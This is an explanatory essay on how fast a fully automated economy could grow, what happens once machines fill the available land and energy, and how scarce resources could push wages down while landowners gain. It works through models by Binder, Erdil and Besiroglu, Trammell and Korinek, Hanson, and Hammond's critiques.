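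Mines could cause longer delays. To double the world's stock of copper in 14 months, miners would have to produce about 680 million tonnes a year, 30 times what they produce now. The mining executive Jonathan Price, quoted in Digital Watch's *Geopolitics of Materials*, says new mines take 10 to 20 years from conception to production. He expects copper demand to double by 2035 and supply to fall 30% short.

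Binder's estimates leave out most of this waiting. For the faster growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, and he excludes order backlogs because they reflect the length of a queue rather than the time it takes to build something. Leaving out these delays is reasonable for an economy that has been growing fast for years. A permit application ties up hardly any machinery, so companies that expected to expand could apply early. But nobody has applied for permits for the mines and power lines that an economy doubling every year would need, so permitting could slow growth considerably in its first years.

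### What the calculation leaves out

Binder's growth rates are for physical output, not GDP. He does not convert them because goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value. The rates therefore provide little direct evidence on whether resources could cap GDP, but physical output is what matters for the number of robots.

The calculation also assumes that machines can do all the work needed to produce goods. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from all the others. He expects machines would have learned the remaining tasks by then. At a growth rate of 0.59, production would take about five years to grow that much.

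Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought computer chips would run short before metals. One argued in the comments that extra spending might not expand chipmaking quickly enough, because the process is so complex and the equipment takes so long to deliver. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could build extra capacity in advance to allow for long delivery times. But he had not studied chips in detail, and he accepted that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The machines that print the most advanced chips could plausibly be such a bottleneck, because only one company, ASML, sells them. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to produce in large numbers.

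Other commenters asked who would buy so much. Factories can keep growing by selling machines to one another, but only if someone wants them to. One reader suggested arms races and vast ideological projects as reasons, and another replied that these were special cases rather than a normal extension of today's economy. Binder expects competition to keep investment high, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that did not.

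Grilo (2026) concludes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible, but that Binder says very little about how likely it is. The likelihood depends partly on investment. With Binder's allowances for depletion and delays, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output, as people do now, would grow by about 14% a year. It would have to reinvest about two-fifths to grow by 30% a year.

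## What would happen once machines had filled the available land and energy?

An automated economy would eventually run short of land for its machines and energy to run them, however much it reinvested. The number of machines might follow the same pattern as the number of farmers in the Malthusian model, where land is fixed. While land and energy are plentiful, machines multiply as fast as they can build one another, much as settlers in British North America doubled their numbers every 25 years. Once machines occupy every usable site, their number can grow only as fast as engineers learn to run more of them on the same land and energy.

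### From open land to full land

Suppose a region has enough land and energy for 1,000 times as many machines as it has today. Each machine builds one copy of itself a year and never wears out. Owners add machines whenever there is power for them, and better designs let the same power run 3% more machines each year. After *t* years, the number of machines, as a multiple of the number at the start, is

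*M* = the smaller of 2^*t* and 1,000 × 1.03^*t*.

| Year | Machines the region could power | Machines at work | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,159 | 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 1,344 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 11 | 1,384 | 1,384 | 35% |
| 12 | 1,426 | 1,426 | 3% |
| 30 | 2,427 | 2,427 | 3% |
| 100 | 19,219 | 19,219 | 3% |

Growth falls from 100% a year to 3% within two years. Output is proportional to the number of machines at work, so it keeps rising. But the region adds only 42 machines in year 12, compared with 512 in year 10, and it does not add 512 in a year again until year 97. No one could have predicted this slowdown from the growth figures for the first ten years.

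The fall is this sudden because every machine needs a fixed amount of power. It would be more gradual if owners could keep adding machines to the full land, with each one producing a little less. If production follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a land share of 30% from the moment the region fills up, the number of machines grows another 42-fold over the next ten years and output grows 14-fold, even without new technology. By the end of that decade, output is growing by about 17% a year, and that rate is still falling.

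In the long run, growth in either case equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share of income, as in the Malthusian model. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 3.3% a year when land's share is 30%, and by 1% when it is 100%. A share of 100% corresponds to machines that each need a fixed amount of power.

### When could growth speed up again?

Those figures take the rate of technical progress as given. But machines could also do research, so more machines would produce more ideas, as more people did in Kremer's model. With land fixed, growth in that model speeds up if land's share is below 1/*b*, where *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

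Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition of their own in an appendix. They use *d* for the returns to accumulable inputs, so 1% more of all of them raises output by *d*%. They use *r* for the returns to research. If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology can keep improving by *r*% a year. Growth accelerates if

*r* + *d* > 1.

They take *r* to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so *d* must be above 0.68. This is Kremer's condition in another form. With *r* at 0.32, keeping up the pace of progress takes about 3.1% more research each time technology improves by 1%, so *b* is 1/*r*, or 3.1. On fixed land, *d* is one minus land's share, so a *d* above 0.68 means a land share below 32%, which is 1/*b*.

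At a share of exactly 32%, technology that is 1% better supports 3.1% more machines, which do 3.1% more research. That just offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas, so the growth rate stays constant.

Growth above the threshold is not necessarily fast. The table shows how the growth rate changes each time output doubles, assuming that the number of machines adjusts fully to each improvement and that doubling research doubles the rate of progress at any given level of technology.

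| Share of income going to land and energy | Change in the growth rate when output doubles |
|---|---|
| 5% | rises by 79% |
| 20% | rises by 30% |
| 30% | rises by 4% |
| 34% | falls by 4% |
| 54% (land in pre-industrial England) | falls by 38% |
| 100% | falls by 77% |

Natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, so full automation would at first accelerate growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth would not begin to slow until the resource share had risen far enough to reverse the condition. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a ceiling of 20 times today's output, the share would reach 32% when output was about 6.4 times today's level.

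Once machines had filled all the available land, even the steady 3% growth in the first example would be hard to maintain. If each doubling of output cut the growth rate by 77%, one doubling would lower it from 3% to 0.7%.

AI might make research more productive. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that *r* would have been about 0.6 if the average ability of researchers had not declined as more people took up research. AI developers could avoid that decline by copying their most capable model. Growth could then accelerate even if land's share were as high as 60%, which is more than it was in pre-industrial England.

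For computer chips, Trammell and Korinek calculate an *r* of about 5, because chips became more efficient five times as fast as the research workforce grew. If research into saving land and energy were as productive, growth could accelerate even after machines had filled the available land. That acceleration probably could not last long, because some important devices, such as electric motors, already waste little energy.

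### Would growth ever become that fast?

Samuel Hammond argues in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. In the simplest models, growth eventually fades if the returns to inputs that can be accumulated are slightly below one, and output becomes infinite if they are slightly above one. Hammond is right about the long run, but crossing the threshold barely changes the next few doublings. In the table, the growth rate rises by 4% each time output doubles if land's share is 30%, and falls by 4% if it is 34%.

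Growth can also be explosive without accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy with constant returns and no technical progress, in which people invest in AI workers and other capital. If an AI worker costs $15,000, their estimate from chip prices at the time, output grows by 30% a year when people save 20% of their income. The cost estimate leaves out robot bodies and depends on how much computing a human brain does. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, people would have to save all their income to reach the same growth rate.

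Hammond also expects the returns to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu took their figure of 0.32 from the same study, so that figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The returns could fall further, but they would have to drop below 0.05 to prevent acceleration as long as land and energy receive 5% of income.

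He also objects that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help much with making them. This weakens the case for accelerating growth, but it matters less for a steady doubling of machines on open land, which requires only that twice as many machines, with twice the land and power, produce twice as much.

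Hammond also argues that people are the ultimate consumers and have only 24 hours in a day. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he expects that production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a related limit, which is that people may want human beings to do certain tasks. They calculate that GDP could still rise eightfold if this applied to a quarter of all tasks and people were very unwilling to accept other goods and services instead. Under assumptions they find more realistic, GDP could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. An eightfold rise would count as explosive growth only if it took less than eight years, so a strong enough preference for human work could prevent explosive growth.

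Another objection comes from research by the economist Thomas Philippon, which Hammond cites. Philippon found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. Machines can multiply on open land without any technical progress, so this matters more once the land is full. If better designs raised the number of machines the region in the first example could support by 3% of the original limit each year, the limit would be four times as high after 100 years, compared with 19 times if the improvements compounded.

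Hammond also doubts that present institutions could survive such rapid change. He points out that China, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite as a precedent, was growing from a much lower base. Growth models do not include courts, planning rules or political resistance, so they provide no answer to this objection. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he thinks a sharper rise would end sooner. Growth in the example region follows this pattern, so his disagreement with the forecasters is partly about how far the economy can expand before growth slows.

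### Who would gain from scarce land and energy?

Suppose a machine in the example costs $20,000. While sites are free, it produces $20,000 worth of new machines a year, and its owner keeps them all. A person who can do the same work can earn $20,000 too. Once every site is full, machine owners compete for sites and bid up the rent until a machine returns its owner only, say, 5% a year, or $1,000. The other $19,000 goes to whoever owns the land and power supply. No employer would pay a person much more than $1,000 a year for the same work, or less than $3 a day. Wages could therefore fall below what a person needs to survive, even though the economy would be more than 1,000 times as large as before.

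Trammell and Korinek credit a 2019 chapter by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with the general result that the share of income going to a fixed, hard-to-replace resource rises towards 100%, even when machines can do all the work.

Wages are less likely to fall if people and machines are not perfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek consider a Cobb-Douglas economy in which technology improves only the machines. Their condition implies that wages keep rising if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below one divided by land's share. If land's share is 5%, that limit is 20, a level at which people and machines would be nearly interchangeable. The limit falls to about 1.9 if land's share is 54%.

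Wages can also fall while land is plentiful. As robots improve, investors may move capital from the tools and buildings that people use at work into robots. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, doubling the efficiency of robots lowers wages by 29% if a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people goes to equipment and human work does not become more productive.

In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economy grows fast while wages fall. Computers become cheaper until it pays to build machines that replace people, and world growth then rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. The shares of the inputs he includes add up to only 77%, so the missing 23% acts like the share of a fixed factor. Growth is fast because he assumes that computer prices halve every two years. If they stopped falling, his formula would give growth of 4.3% again (1% technical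 progress divided by 23%).

Wages in Hanson's model fall as fast as computer prices, so they also halve every two years. He notes that they could drop below what people need to survive if machines cost less to maintain. But wages can rise instead if people want other people to perform some services. If such work keeps a 5% share of income, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages double about every 28 months.

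In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He expects technical progress to slow eventually, leaving land and energy as the main constraints. These estimates are personal guesses and concern only wages. People could still live well on income from other sources.

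Hanson similarly argues that if people own a constant fraction of all capital, their incomes can rise rapidly while wages collapse. The danger is greatest for people who own nothing, because they also need land for food and housing. Someone who earns $30,000 and spends $10,000 on land could not afford the same amount of land if rents quadrupled to $40,000, even if everything else became free. Someone who already owned enough land would not have to pay the higher rent.

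*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the price of scarce resources such as land only when it reduces total spending on automated goods, leaving people more money to bid for those resources. Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on automated goods, and the price of those goods halves. If people buy 50% more, they spend $45 and have an extra $15 to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend $90 and have less left for land than before.

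Governments could also tax the rent and share out the money. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, so it discourages production much less than a tax on machines would. In the example, rent is 95% of output once the region is full. A 10% tax on that rent would raise about 135 times the region's original output by year 12. Whether people without land received any of the money would depend on politics.

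### How well does the comparison with human populations hold?

Engineers can redesign machines to need less land and energy, while the amount of food a person needs has hardly changed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth has enough energy for 1,000 to 10,000 times as many workers as there are people, if each worker uses as much energy as a person does today. If the workers were software on computers close to the limits of physics, there could be about ten million times as many. Better design could therefore raise the limit a thousandfold or more. But an economy that doubled every year would use up a thousandfold increase in ten years, so redesign would delay the fall in growth without preventing it.

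The Malthusian prediction that nearly everyone ends up at subsistence is less likely to apply to an automated economy. In that model, extra children eventually consume the gains from better technology, but machines multiply only if someone pays for them. In the full region, owners need 3% of output to build all the machines they can power, so the other 97% is available for people to consume. Incomes could stay high indefinitely if people received a share of that 97%.

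People who depended on wages would have less protection than medieval workers did. After a plague, England's population took more than a century to recover half its losses, and the survivors earned higher wages in the meantime. Machines that doubled every year could replace the same losses within a year. New technology would likewise raise workers' wages only briefly, until more machines arrived to compete with them.

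Owners and governments could also decide to stop before the land was full. Competition would make this difficult, because a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England once banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. A limit on land use would be easier to enforce within a country, since factories and solar farms are much harder to hide than blueprints.

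If the region in the example reserved half its land and energy for other uses, it would fill the rest about a year earlier than it would have filled the whole. It would then have half as many machines, and making up the difference would take about 23 years at 3% growth.
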